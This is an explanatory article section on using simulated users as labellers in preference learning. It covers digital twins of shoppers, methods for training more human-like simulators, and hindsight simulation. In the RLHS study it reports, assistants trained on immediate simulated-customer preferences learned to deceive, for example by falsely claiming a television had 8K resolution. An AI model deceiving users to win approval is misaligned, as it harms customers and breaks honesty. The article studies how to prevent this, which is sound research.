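Generous ratings are harmless if they raise every answer's score by the same amount, because comparisons depend only on differences, but they do harm when they raise bad answers most. Suppose a person would rate two answers 2 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a simulated user rates them 4 and 4.5. With these ratings as rewards and β = 1, the chance of choosing the better answer falls from 88% to 62%, and a learner will underestimate how much the difference between the answers matters.

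The simulated user's behaviour matters even if its judgements are perfect. If every customer in a reward model's training conversations is patient and well informed, the data contain no evidence about how to treat someone who is terse, confused or angry. The assistant would then work best for people who behave like the simulated user.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then gave a language model each person's profile so that it could act as their "digital twin". The twins rated their own satisfaction more conservatively than the people did, so simulated users aren't always too generous. The twins matched people on whether to buy anything with an F1 score of 0.9 (a measure that combines missed purchases and false alarms), but a twin that always bought something would reach the same score if 82% of people did. Only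 about 2% of the pairs of person and twin chose the same product. This last figure is the most worrying for preference learning, since the product someone chooses is the preference that a learner is trying to infer.

### Training better simulated users

Results from the second half of 2026 suggest that prompting is a weak way to make simulated users behave like real ones. In *AutoSim*, a classifier could tell simulated search sessions from real ones under every prompt tested, including prompts with examples of terse human messages. Its score never fell below 0.85, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Editing the model's weights closed the gap, and only this edit removed a bias in the evaluation of search systems.

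*TRACER* (2026) criticises earlier training methods for optimising one reply at a time, and tries to match the course of whole human conversations instead. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator for replies that are hard to tell from the real user's. A language-model judge rated this simulator's replies as more human than those of a simulator trained to say the same things as the user, and both simulators' replies were about equally close to what the user had said.

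*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) reviews research showing that more realistic simulated users tend to lower an agent's measured performance. But lower performance alone doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Zhou and colleagues tested four specialised simulators, and the agent succeeded less often with each of them than with people. The researchers think this is because the simulators struggled to follow complicated role-play instructions, and the simulators' low scores on the index support that explanation.

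One of the four was a version of HumanLM, a simulator from Stanford. It scored only 46.9, on tasks quite unlike the Reddit discussions its creators had studied. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes a month that two of those creators, Wu and Khatua, spent trying to train it on synthetic replies. When they asked a language model to comment on a Reddit post about politics and social media, it agreed or disagreed for much the same few reasons each time. Real users also mocked the post's author, wrote about their feelings or analysed how Reddit works.

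They then trained one model on 10,000 artificial replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, with the same algorithm and computing power. The reward was the similarity between the model's reply and the recorded one. It rose steadily on artificial replies but barely changed on real ones, so a researcher who had only the artificial data would have concluded that the training worked.

To find the cause, Wu and Khatua measured how well Qwen3-8B, which had been trained on neither dataset, could predict the replies. It predicted GPT-4o-mini's replies about as well as its own, while human replies varied much more and were harder to predict. They conclude that training on artificial replies teaches a model to stay within a range that all language models already share. However, their reward makes the human data look especially hard. If a post could attract a joke, a complaint or an analysis, a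 simulator that produces all three in the right proportions will still often fail to match the one recorded reply. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the model learned nothing about people.

### Judging advice after the outcome

Even a perfect imitation of a user can be a bad labeller if the user hasn't yet found out whether the assistant's advice was good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS*, using shopping assistants that know the details of three products. A language model played a customer with a fixed requirement, decided what to buy and said which of two assistants it preferred. The researchers trained the assistant on those preferences.

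The experimenters scored the customer's real benefit separately. It was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the simulated customer gave its preference straight after the conversation, training raised its satisfaction but made the real benefit negative. In one example, a customer needed an 8K television. The assistant recommended the cheapest set, at $1,010, and claimed that it had 8K resolution, although its resolution was unknown.

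The remedy, called hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate the outcome of the purchase. The customer learns whether the product met the requirement before giving a preference. An assistant trained this way recommended the cheapest TV with 8K, at $1,438. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant can't influence them by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues use the softmax rule in their theory. They prove that the further ahead a Boltzmann-rational evaluator sees, the closer its feedback gets to what it would be with full knowledge of the consequences. In their experiments, a language model simulated the customer and believed the assistant's false claims, which is how they discovered that training on immediate preferences rewards deception. By contrast, a softmax labeller whose rewards are the customer's real benefits will usually prefer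 the honest assistant.

They then tested the two trained assistants with 200 people. Each person had a set requirement, talked to one assistant and decided whether to buy. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Result with people | Trained on immediate preferences | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
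| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally at first, so a study that ended then would not have found the difference. The result is stronger evidence than agreement between simulated and human labels, because the experimenters trained with simulated customers and then measured the effect on real ones.

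They also checked the labels directly, with 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The language model preferred the same assistant as the majority in all ten, and 95% of its actions, such as buying or leaving, matched people's. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a model that was right only 74% of the time would still match the majority in all ten about once in 20 tries. The customers' goals were also unusually clear, since participants had to find a product with one required feature and nobody had to guess what they liked. The digital twins of Sun and colleagues had to reproduce people's tastes, and they almost never chose the same product as those people.
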